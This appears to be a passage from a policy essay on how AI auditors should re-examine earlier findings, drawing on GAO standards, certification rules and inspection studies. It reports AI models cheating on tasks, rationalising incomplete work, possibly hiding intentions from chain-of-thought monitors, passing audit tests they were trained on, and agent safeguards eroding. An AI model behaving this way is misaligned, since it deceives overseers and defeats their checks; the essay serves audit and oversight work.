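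Grant auditors must also follow the more general *Government Auditing Standards*, often called the Yellow Book, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Performance audits examine how well a programme works, unlike financial audits, which examine an organisation's accounts. The revision mainly changed how audit organisations manage the quality of their own work.

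An auditor planning a performance audit asks managers to identify earlier audits and other studies that directly relate to its objectives, and whether the organisation has carried out their recommendations. The auditor must evaluate the organisation's corrective action on earlier findings that are "significant within the context of the audit objectives". The auditor uses this information to assess risk and decide how much to test the fixes. In a financial audit, the duty covers earlier findings that could significantly affect the subject matter. GAO includes no such duty among its additional requirements for reviews of financial statements, which are much narrower than audits.

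GAO defines significance as the relative importance of a matter in its context, judged by factors including its size, nature, effect and relevance, and the needs of an objective third party who knows the relevant facts. By this standard, an auditor of OpenAI's monitoring would have to evaluate the patches for the July flaws, but an auditor studying whether OpenAI's models help people make biological weapons could leave them out. Leaving out unrelated fixes saves time and makes it more likely that people with the relevant expertise will check each fix. But a fix could go unexamined for years if it didn't affect the objectives of any later audit.

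An audit's objectives largely determine which earlier findings the auditor follows up. GAO lets auditors adjust the objectives as they work, but they may not be able to when the objectives are set by law. In most AI assessments a contract sets the objectives, so a developer could negotiate an audit that left out a doubtful fix, and the auditor would still meet the follow-up standard. To prevent this, an AI rule could give someone other than the developer the final say over the objectives, or require auditors to follow up the most serious findings whatever the objectives are.

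Auditors also rely on managers to tell them about earlier work. In grant audits, they can check the public clearinghouse for work that managers leave out. AI developers and their evaluators often keep assessments confidential, so a new auditor might never hear of an unfavourable one that the company failed to mention. GAO's category of "other studies" is broad enough to include model evaluations and incident reviews, so an AI auditor could ask for these under a similar rule.

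If managers ignore an earlier finding, the auditor can treat that as a separate problem. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, which appears to belong to the previous edition, includes among its examples of control deficiencies a failure by managers to assess a deficiency already reported to them and then either correct it or conclude that it needs no correction. An AI auditor could check every earlier finding this way with little effort, by asking for the developer's written assessment of each. Failing to assess a finding would be a management problem even if the original flaw turned out to be harmless. A developer that had considered the finding and accepted the risk would pass this check, though the auditor might still think the decision wrong.

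The standards also make it easier for one auditor to build on another's work. In financial audits and examinations (engagements in which the auditor gives an opinion on a particular subject), GAO requires auditors to make their documentation available to other auditors on request, subject to the law. In an examination, the documentation must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. An AI auditor with notes like these could repeat an attack on a monitoring system step by step. However, the Illinois Act allows a developer, for security reasons, to stop auditors from keeping such material. As a compromise, the developer could store the auditor's full notes on its own premises and show them to the next auditor.

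GAO's list of possible audit criteria includes an organisation's past performance. That criterion could help with findings that have no stated target, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage. A later auditor who used the same method could at least report whether coverage had improved.

An auditor might also cite GAO's standards under the Illinois Act's clause on accepted auditing standards and best practices, as evidence that good practice includes evaluating the fixes for significant earlier findings. Since the Act requires an audit of the whole framework every year, a serious deviation from the framework would nearly always be significant to the next audit. The argument would not cover every minor deviation, and a developer could reply that GAO wrote its standards for audits of public money. Still, the standards give an Illinois auditor a better basis for insisting on follow-up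 than the Act does alone.

### Certification: a visit every year

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control something such as quality or information security. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for companies that audit and certify these systems. According to IAS (2021), an accreditation body that checks certifiers against this standard, a certifier must carry out a surveillance audit of each client at least once a calendar year, except in years when it audits the client for a new certificate. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify.

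Certifiers have little room to postpone these visits. In March 2019, European Accreditation was asked about a recertification audit that slips from December to January, leaving a calendar year with no audit. It replied that the requirement was explicit and that certifiers could be stricter but not more lenient. A fixed date stops a developer under pressure from repeatedly postponing its audit, but it doesn't guarantee a visit soon after an important change.

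Under the standard's 2011 edition, since superseded, the opening meeting of an on-site audit included confirming the status of findings from the previous audit and explaining that the audit relies on sampling, according to the Italian accreditation body Accredia (2011). Confirming a status at a meeting might mean only asking the client.

LRQA, a certification company, says it reviews any outstanding findings at surveillance visits and normally follows up minor nonconformities (less serious failures to meet a requirement) at the next visit. It may also examine the client's process for corrective action, which can help an auditor judge fixes they didn't sample. If a developer routinely looks for the cause of a problem and tests its own repairs, its unexamined fixes are more likely to work than those of a developer that closes a finding as soon as an engineer reports a change.

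LRQA normally agrees the areas for a surveillance visit with the client at the previous one. Advance notice helps the client have the right people and records ready, but it could also let a developer tidy up the areas on the agenda and neglect the rest. GAO's standards for performance audits allow auditors to withhold their plans if disclosure could significantly impair their ability to gather evidence, as with an unannounced count of cash. An AI auditor could agree the broad areas in advance without disclosing which fixes they will test.

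The certification rules also cover a change of auditor. According to IAS, a new certifier that takes account of a client's existing certificate must obtain and keep sufficient evidence, such as reports and documentation on corrective actions for any nonconformity. A similar rule in Illinois would stop a developer from leaving its old findings behind by hiring a new auditor.

Certifiers are starting to apply these rules to AI. In April 2026 the Indian accreditation body, NABCB, issued its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* for companies that want accreditation to certify AI management systems. The checklist combines the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 with those of ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for this kind of certification. A developer that sought a certificate under the scheme would therefore face regular return visits even where no law required an audit.

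The table compares the rules by what prompts a check, how much the auditor must cover, who chooses what to check, and how much freedom the auditor has.

| Arrangement | What prompts a check | What the auditor must cover | Who selects | What the auditor may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of grant findings (eCFR) | Each audit, normally annual | The status of every finding on the recipient's list | Nobody, because the rule covers all of them | How much evidence each entry needs |
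| Full testing of grant programmes (eCFR) | For large programmes, a serious problem in the last audit, other signs of increased risk, or no full test in the last two | Large programmes that are not low-risk, some high-risk smaller ones, and enough others to reach 20 or 40 per cent of spending | The auditor, following fixed steps; an agency can add a programme if it pays | Which smaller programmes are high-risk, and which others to add |
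| Government performance audits (GAO) | An audit whose objectives relate to an earlier finding | Corrective action on findings significant to those objectives | The auditor, with managers identifying the earlier work | What counts as significant, and how far to test the fixes |
| Management-system certification (IAS, LRQA) | The calendar year | At LRQA, outstanding findings plus themes for the visit | The certifier, normally after agreeing the areas with the client | Whether to audit more often than once a year, but not less |

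## Whether re-examination should be mandatory or left to the auditor

US grant auditors must follow up every earlier finding, while auditors of government performance need only evaluate fixes relevant to their current objectives. For AI developers, a law, standard or contract could likewise specify which findings the auditor must revisit, or the auditor could be left to decide. Which is better depends on how far others can rely on the auditor's judgement and motives, and on how much time a fixed list would leave for other work.

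### The case for fixed rules

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace them, so the auditor has a reason to avoid awkward findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, warns that there is clear precedent for this kind of conflict. A severe finding that returns is especially awkward, because it shows that the developer's announced fix failed. An auditor free to choose which findings to re-examine can avoid that one without writing anything false, by re-examining others, whereas a fixed rule would prevent this.

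Regulators could deal with the conflict more directly by changing who picks and pays the auditor. In January 2015 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat issued guidelines for assigning environmental auditors to firms at random, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The guidelines also ended negotiation over fees and introduced random checks of auditors' reports by independent technical staff. An auditor under such rules could have wide discretion with less temptation to misuse it. But Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, so the state would have to change its law first. The policy analyst Keller Scholl also writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to push AI auditors to improve their methods.

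Scholl also expects auditors who compete for developers' business to do the minimum the rules require, as quickly and cheaply as they can. If he is right, the rules need to require auditors to re-examine severe findings, but auditors would still neglect any findings the rules left out and check the mandatory ones as lightly as the rules allowed.

Even an auditor with no financial worries may come to favour findings that are easy to check. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post about how agencies choose whom to inspect, describes this habit at the US tax authority. The agency gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, so it audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, although it can recover little money from them. An AI auditor with the same habit would repeat an old attack on a model, because that produces a clear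 result, but would not re-examine a finding that managers overrule their safety staff. A rule based on severity would keep both findings on the list.

Fixed rules also make results easier to compare. Suppose the auditors of two developers each re-examine ten fixes and report that nine work. If the auditors chose the ten themselves, one may have picked easy cases, so a reader can't tell which developer repairs its problems better. If both auditors had to re-examine every severe finding, the reader could at least compare the results for those. The comparison fails if the auditors define "severe" differently, as they may well do at present.

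Finally, a rule that requires auditors to re-examine severe findings helps keep those findings from being forgotten when auditors change, staff leave, or someone marks a finding as closed. The rule can let the auditor leave out a severe finding for a stated reason, since a check wastes several days if the developer has shut down the system concerned and nothing similar has replaced it.

### The case for leaving it to the auditor

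An auditor inside a company learns things that no rule-maker could have anticipated. For example, an engineer may mention that the team responsible for a monitoring patch has moved to another project. The patch is then clearly worth checking, even if the earlier auditor rated the flaw it was meant to fix as minor. Fixed routines can also miss whole categories of problem. Raji and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tested facial recognition products but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. As a result, it missed that the technology was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

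These are good reasons to let an auditor add findings to a mandatory list, but much weaker reasons to let the auditor remove a severe one. However, re-examining the mandatory findings may leave no time for additions.

A rule limited to severe findings would take less time than the grant rule, but the required checks can still exceed the time available. Eight severe findings at three person-days each would use 24 of the 30 person-days that the pilot at OpenAI had. If the audit found four more, the next auditor would need 36 person-days for these checks alone. Auditors who shortened every check to fit could turn the audit into the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

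Auditors could make re-examination less work by saving their tests. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems might share audit work, found that practitioners wanted to rerun a successful attack whenever the system changed. Software engineers do the same with regression tests, which check whether an old fault has returned. Rerunning an attack may take very little time if the first auditor recorded its goal, the sequence of prompts, the relevant context and the basis for judging the outcome. But many findings about company practices can't be rechecked this way, because the auditor has to interview people and read new records each time.

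An auditor could also verify some fixes before the re-audit begins. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a deadline for each required repair. When the person responsible reports that the repair is complete, the auditors schedule a follow-up that covers only that repair. The audit's restrictions end once the auditors have verified the repair, so the developer has a reason to want the check. A follow-up this narrow may miss a neighbouring weakness, and it can't show whether the fix will last. But a re-auditor can usually spend less time on a recently verified fix than on an unchecked one.

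The remaining objection to a fixed list is that the developer knows in advance what auditors will check. For severe findings this is partly desirable, because the rule is meant to make the developer fix them. Conversable Economist similarly argues that workplaces with several years of poor safety records should worry about a visit from the regulator. A fixed list does harm when the developer tidies up the listed findings and neglects the rest, like a certification client that knows the agenda in advance. Auditors can limit this by keeping their tests secret and choosing some unlisted findings at random to re-examine.

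### What two studies of inspections found

Two studies estimated how much it matters who or what selects inspection targets, but both concern which sites to inspect. A re-auditor is already at the site and must choose among known problems there, so applying either study to the choice of earlier findings is an inference.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for a treatment group of industrial plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants only slightly increased their compliance with pollution rules. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself, so the researchers suspected that the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants.

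The researchers built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of removing discretion. In it, the regulator receives an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. The regulator concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator's information about pollution was poor.

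The result is evidence that informed judgement works much better than random selection. It may overstate the value of discretion in an AI audit, because a public regulator chose the inspectors' targets in India. An auditor who depends on the developer for fees may have better information and still not use it to look for problems.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee each year. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed workplaces whose injury rates had been high two years earlier. Many local offices could not inspect their whole list, so each entered the number it expected to manage and OSHA's software drew that many at random. The study could therefore compare similar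 workplaces that differed only in whether they had been drawn. Its sample contained 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which 6,977 had been selected for inspection.

On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, an account by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a fall of 4 per cent at inspected workplaces in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which covered four years and a slightly smaller sample. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Arnold Ventures called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The estimates differ partly because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces that were not selected in the random draw, and the 4 per cent figure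 is not adjusted for this.

Johnson and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. According to figures quoted in Conversable Economist, choosing those with the highest average injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. A machine-learning model that predicted future injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and one that predicted where an inspection would do the most good, 2.2 times as many. The simple four-year average would therefore have achieved most of the gain. Conversable Economist attributes this to injury rates, which vary so much from year to year that a single bad year is a poor guide to lasting danger.

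The Indian study compared a regulator's judgement with chance, while the American study compared formulas with a lottery among high-injury workplaces. Together they suggest that an auditor should not spend most of the time on random checks, and should give a record of repeated trouble more weight than a single bad result. Neither study compared human judgement with a good formula, so they don't show whether an auditor would choose better than a rule based on severity and past repeats. That comparison would settle the argument about mandatory re-examination.

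The American study also provides some evidence about how organisations respond to the threat of a check. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected in that year or the next than workplaces just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA had not inspected, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between those just above the cut-off and those just below it. They also found no signs that employers had under-reported injuries to stay below the cut-off. But OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. An AI developer with a mandatory list would know which findings were on it, so the evidence from OSHA does little to rule out that the developer would tailor its work to the list.

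### What is different about AI developers

OSHA has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces, while only a small number of companies train the most advanced AI models. Researchers therefore don't have thousands of past cases from which to estimate a formula for AI findings, and any mandatory rule will have to rest mainly on reasoning about which failures would do the most harm. The small number of companies also makes judgement more valuable, because an auditor can get to know a single developer better than an OSHA inspector can know each factory. But the developer also gets to know the auditor, and may learn to predict which findings the auditor will re-examine.

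Developers also replace models within months. OSHA could use injury figures from two years earlier because a factory's hazards tend to persist, though *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, cautions that past records don't guarantee where the worst hazards are today. A developer's practices tend to outlast its models, so a long record is probably a better guide to the practices than to the models. A rule should refer to whatever severe findings are on record at the time of the audit, because a list of particular models or tests written into law would soon be out of date.

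The shortage of qualified auditors is an argument both for and against mandatory re-examination. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, which will be difficult. New auditors have less experience to draw on when choosing which findings to re-examine, so a rule would protect against their mistakes. But every mandatory check takes time from the few experts who could be looking for new problems. This favours a short mandatory list over a requirement to re-examine everything.

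Requiring re-examination only of severe findings depends on agreement about severity, and AI auditing has no agreed scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would let each company's safety framework define which failures are more severe. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a sample report in which a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for a proper investigation, and routine deletion has removed key data before investigators could see it. The report rates this problem "Medium". An auditor worried about AI agents that hide their actions could reasonably rate it severe, because without logs nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. Under such a rule, a developer could reduce the number of mandatory re-examinations by arguing for lower ratings.

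AI systems also differ from factories in that a developer can train them on past tests. A guard rail that a factory installs only to satisfy an inspector still protects the workers. A model trained on an auditor's old prompts may pass the old test but misbehave as before when the wording changes. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, for example if a published test ends up in the training data. Brundage and colleagues say that audit criteria need protection against gaming, and saved regression tests need it more than most. A rule can safely specify which finding the auditor must re-examine, but if it also specifies the exact test, a pass will gradually become weaker evidence that the problem is fixed.

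### A mandatory core, with shares for judgement and chance

These considerations favour a mixed design, in which the auditor must re-examine a small core of earlier findings, chooses some of the others by judgement, and draws a few more at random. The mandatory core prevents an auditor from quietly avoiding severe findings. Choosing some by judgement lets the auditor use what they learn during the engagement. Drawing others at random keeps the developer from assuming that any finding will go unchecked, and gives the auditor some evidence about fixes nobody had reason to suspect.

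The mandatory core should contain every finding that the earlier auditor rated severe, whether or not the developer has closed it. The rating scale should not be one that the developer wrote. The core should also include repeat findings, whatever their rating, because a problem that has survived one fix is more likely to survive another. The OSHA result about longer injury records supports this, though only by analogy.

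An auditor may leave a severe finding out of the core, but must give a written reason in the audit report. Good reasons include that someone independent recently verified the fix and the system has not materially changed since, or that the system has been removed and has no successor that could have the same problem. The developer's statement that it has fixed the problem is not enough, because the re-examination would test that statement. The true reason may also be that the auditor ran out of time or was refused access, in which case the fix stays unverified. The next auditor can check whether each written reason still holds.

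Giving written reasons takes little work, perhaps a paragraph for each finding. An auditor can still make a bad choice, but has to put their name to it. An auditor who left out an awkward finding to please the developer would have to invent a justification, which a regulator or a later auditor could check against the facts.

For the discretionary share, the auditor might choose findings because of a staff change, a new product or an employee complaint. Besides workplaces with many injuries, OSHA's lists included some that had reported very low injury rates or had not answered its survey, so that it could check whether their figures were reliable. An AI auditor could likewise pick a difficult finding that the developer closed within a day, or one whose closing record contains no evidence.

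Suppose a re-auditor has 20 person-days for 25 earlier findings, five of them severe. One severe finding concerns a product the developer has withdrawn, so the auditor leaves it out and explains why. The other four take three days each, or 12 in all. The auditor spends four days on findings chosen by judgement and four on findings drawn at random from the rest.

The random share reduces what the re-examination achieves. If the Indian result carried over as a ratio of three to one, a day spent on a random check would achieve a third as much as a day spent on a chosen one. If a day on the core is worth as much as a day on a finding chosen by judgement, giving a fifth of the time to random checks would reduce the total benefit by about 13 per cent. The true loss is probably smaller, because an auditor picks the most suspicious findings first and each further choice is less promising. Neither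 inspection study tested such a mixture, so the proportions are a matter of judgement. An auditor might use a larger random share for a developer with many unverified fixes, and a larger core for one with several severe findings.

The core may still need more time than the audit allows. If so, the auditor should ask for more time before dropping either of the other shares. If the developer refuses, the auditor can rank the severe findings, check the most dangerous ones properly and explain why they skipped the rest. This is more useful than a shallow check of all of them because the reader can see exactly which fixes remain untested.

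### Who could set the core

A legislature could write the core into law. Illinois, for example, could amend its Act to require auditors to re-examine every severe deviation reported the year before. The duty would apply to all large developers, and none could negotiate an exemption. But legislatures act slowly, and the terms they choose may become outdated. If the law defined severity by the harms that worried legislators in 2026, auditors in 2030 might have to spend their time on those harms and neglect newer ones. Developers would also lobby over the definition.

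A standards body could revise the core more often. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit oversight body modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could enforce them, for instance by revoking an auditor's accreditation. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed had specific standards that helped define an audit's scope, so AI auditing would be unusual without them. The oversight body would first have to be created. The main risk is that the people who know enough to write the standard will often have worked for developers, or hope to, and may set a severity threshold that few findings reach.

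A contract is the quickest option, because a developer and an auditor could agree on a core for their next engagement without waiting for anyone else. They could also fit the core to the developer's systems. However, the developer could still negotiate to keep a doubtful fix out of the audit, and outsiders would notice only if the developer published the clause that defines the core.

The developer could also put the core in its published safety framework, much as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes for the verification of repairs. The annual audit in Illinois would then cover that commitment, but the developer could weaken it by amending the framework.

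These options can be combined. A law could require a core and make auditors explain why they left out any severe finding, while a standards body defines severity and updates the definition. Contracts could then add findings to the core but not remove them. Until a law or standards body sets that minimum, an auditor can ask for the same terms in the contract and decline the work if the developer refuses, though that will be hard for an auditor who needs the fee.

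## Listing earlier findings and ranking them by risk

A re-auditor needs a complete list of earlier findings, because a finding missing from the list cannot be selected, whether by rule, by judgement or by chance. To compare the findings, the auditor also needs to know, for each one, how much harm a failed fix could cause, how likely the failure is, and how long a check would take.

### Where the findings come from

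The obvious starting point is the last audit report, preferably unredacted. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

Outside evaluations often present findings as recommendations. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it recommended changes to incident tracking, additional tests and filtering of training data. Each recommendation implies a weakness, so each belongs on the list for Anthropic's next audit. Findings about one developer can also appear in reports on the whole industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers' internal use of AI, but it also includes results from a red-team exercise at Anthropic (an authorised attempt to defeat its defences), some of which METR had not discussed before. An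 auditor who collected only reports on Anthropic would miss these results.

Developers also disclose problems in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it, and an auditor who reads only a developer's risk report can miss them. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compares this with the system card, where Anthropic disclosed that three of the employees had first called it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

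Within the company, the auditor can ask for incident records, internal test results and interviews with staff, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists among possible sources for internal auditors. An outside auditor should also ask for the internal auditors' reports and any record of concerns employees have raised. Employees sometimes know that a problem continued after managers marked it as closed, though a single complaint may be mistaken.

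The auditor should compile this list before looking at any status list from the developer, such as the one US grant recipients must give their auditors. If a finding is only on the auditor's list, the developer either forgot it or chose to leave it out, and both are reasons to check it.

### Merging duplicates and recording who closed each finding

Several sources will describe the same problem, so the auditor has to decide which entries to merge. One hard case is Anthropic's trouble with chains of thought, the reasoning its models write out. Developers try to keep this reasoning out of the process that rewards a model during training, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out its real intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents in which Anthropic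 failed to do this. The first involved a miscommunication and affected Claude Opus 4. In the second, a technical error exposed the reasoning in a small number of training episodes for Opus 4.6. In the third, a separate technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought and went unnoticed for a long time, affecting Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The auditor would do better to record one finding, that Anthropic's process does not reliably keep reasoning away from the reward, and list the three incidents under it. A separate entry for each model would hide the fact that a single error reached three of them, and merging everything would hide the fact that Anthropic had failed three times. A useful test for merging two problems is whether the same fix would resolve both. Correcting one technical error would not have prevented the other, but a better process might have prevented both.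 Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the earlier error in Opus 4.6. Recorded this way, the problem is a repeat finding and belongs in the mandatory core whatever its rating.

Each entry should also record who closed the finding, when, and on what evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR marked some issues as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed the cause, then withdrew the objection when Anthropic explained it privately. This is better than a developer closing its own finding, because METR is independent, but METR accepted an explanation without running a test. Another auditor could not read the messages, so the entry should include where the correspondence is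 kept. When METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI automating research, it reused non-public information from a previous review, which a new auditor would have had to request.

### Finding what somebody reworded or dropped

Anthropic gave METR the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review of the revised version, along with one it had already resolved privately. METR (2026) published both reviews and advised readers to use the first, which covers the report as METR first received it. The second review lists the removed issues in an appendix, where a later auditor can find them.

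An issue may disappear from a reviewer's list because the developer solved the problem, or because it changed the sentence the reviewer had criticised. METR's second review no longer lists as open its objection to Anthropic's claim that, in the lapses Anthropic knew of, Opus 4.6 had made no apparent attempt to hide what it was doing from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR had replied that the model often rationalised incomplete work, for instance by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". METR still gives this behaviour as an example of clear misalignment, so a re-auditor should keep it on the list.

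Omissions are harder to spot than changes of wording. Anthropic stated in its 2025 report that its conclusions depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR noticed that the 2026 report did not list this assumption and rated the omission significant. METR had also reviewed the 2025 report, but a new auditor would have to compare the two reports to find the omission.

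The auditor can prevent some of these losses by giving each finding a permanent number, keeping its original wording, and adding dated notes without deleting anything. The wording should come from the unredacted report where possible, because findings may be reworded for publication. METR, for example, rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

### When the finding concerns a retired model

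A finding about a retired model carries over to its successor if the developer still uses the training method, safeguard or decision process that caused the problem. The auditor should close the finding only after checking all three, and record the reason for closing it.

OpenAI's version of the chain-of-thought error illustrates the first of these. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the AI models that OpenAI used to score its systems during training could read the systems' reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a tool to detect the error and scanned past training runs. It said the error affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. That makes it less urgent to look for the same error in GPT-5.5's own training. But Redwood Research warns that OpenAI sometimes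 trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on a flaw even after the original error is corrected. The auditor therefore needs to ask where the successor's training data came from as well as how the developer trained it.

More obviously, safeguards and decisions can outlast a model. If OpenAI's monitoring system failed to record some actions by agents running on an old model, it may miss the same actions by agents running on a new one. SecureBio's complaint that it had only four days to test Astra concerns how OpenAI schedules releases, so it would remain relevant even if OpenAI withdrew Astra.

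The auditor should be slower to carry over good results than bad ones, because wrongly carrying over a good result could leave a dangerous model untested, while the same mistake with a bad result leads to an unnecessary check. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different equipment and detection procedures for the two.

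### How compliance decays between checks

The longest record of what happens between inspections comes from drug manufacturing. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used data from repeated US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections to study how well drug plants around the world kept to their quality routines. They found that adherence tended to decay over time and that this was widespread, though plants differed a lot. FDA inspections halted the decay, and acquisitions appeared to do the same, but mergers appeared to make it worse.

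In University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributes lapses to people becoming complacent about steps they have repeated many times. A merger adds distractions, such as the fear of losing a job. In an acquisition, a healthier firm usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality controls. In Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen concluded from the study that a plant is more likely to need an inspection the longer it has gone without one, and that the FDA should inspect after any merger. In the same publication, the economist Richard Manning found the main result unsurprising and noted that the data could not show how to prevent the lapses.

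In *Erratum*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen later corrected the sign of one coefficient, which concerned how the effect of time since the last inspection varied with an inspection outcome. Newer data are consistent with their main finding. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a study of FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, associated longer gaps between inspections with lower compliance. But the FDA chooses which plants to inspect partly by risk, so plants with long gaps may differ from the rest in other ways, and the association may overstate or understate the effect of time.

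A drug plant repeats the same process for years, while an AI developer keeps changing its systems. The two are most alike in the routines that the developer's staff repeat, such as reading alerts or reviewing code. For example, a team that promised after an audit to read every serious alert may gradually stop doing so.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen at an AI developer. It models an unnamed company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the agent submits more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and loosen control, so safeguards that were supposed to back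 each other up weaken together.

The model also includes a sudden failure. When the developer switches to a new AI model, its monitoring may still be suited to the old one, which immediately leaves a gap.

Carlucci and colleagues built their model from public documents and state that they have not confirmed that any of this occurs in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. Their work suggests where an auditor might look, while the drug studies are evidence of actual decay in another industry. Neither measures how often fixes fail at AI developers.

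An auditor with inside access can look for drift directly. Useful measures include the share of agent activity that is monitored, the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. If exceptions have doubled since the last audit, the auditor has reason to doubt earlier fixes to the agent's permissions, even if the written policy has not changed.

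### What makes a finding urgent

When choosing which plants to inspect, the FDA considers factors such as the type of facility, its compliance history, whether the agency has inspected it in the last four years, and signs of hazard. The agency also makes limited inspections to follow up on a single corrective action. A re-auditor can rank findings by similar criteria.

Severity should measure the harm that could follow if the fix has failed. The auditor may have to rate it again, because earlier reviewers often rated something else. For example, METR labelled its issues with the Opus 4.6 report "minor", "significant" or "critical" according to how far each one undermined Anthropic's conclusion, so a dangerous flaw that Anthropic had described accurately might not count as an issue.

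A finding is also more serious if other safeguards depend on the fix. METR thought the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were not sensitive enough, and that this weakened Anthropic's case on three of the eight routes to sabotage in the report, including the poisoning of training data for future models. In the model by Carlucci and colleagues, the team that sets policies and permissions affects the engineers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. The auditor should therefore rate an out-of-date policy by everything that relies on it, even if the problem looks clerical.

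The chance that a fix is missing or has failed depends on whether the developer made it, whether it worked at first and whether it still works. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three times a year, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Suppose each release has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a fix. The chance that the fix survives three releases is then 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the auditor also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the developer made the fix and an 80 per cent chance that it worked at first, the chance that it works today is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.73, or about 0.53. That leaves a chance of about 0.47 that the fix is missing or has failed. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows how moderate doubts about each step can combine into a large chance of failure.

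Time since the last check and changes since then overlap as risk factors, so an auditor should not count the same risk twice. A known change, such as a new model or a reorganised team, immediately raises the chance of failure. Time also matters because staff may have made small changes that nobody recorded. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates audit conclusions about governance as the slowest to go out of date, but the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues suggests that daily practice can drift while the formal structure stays the same.

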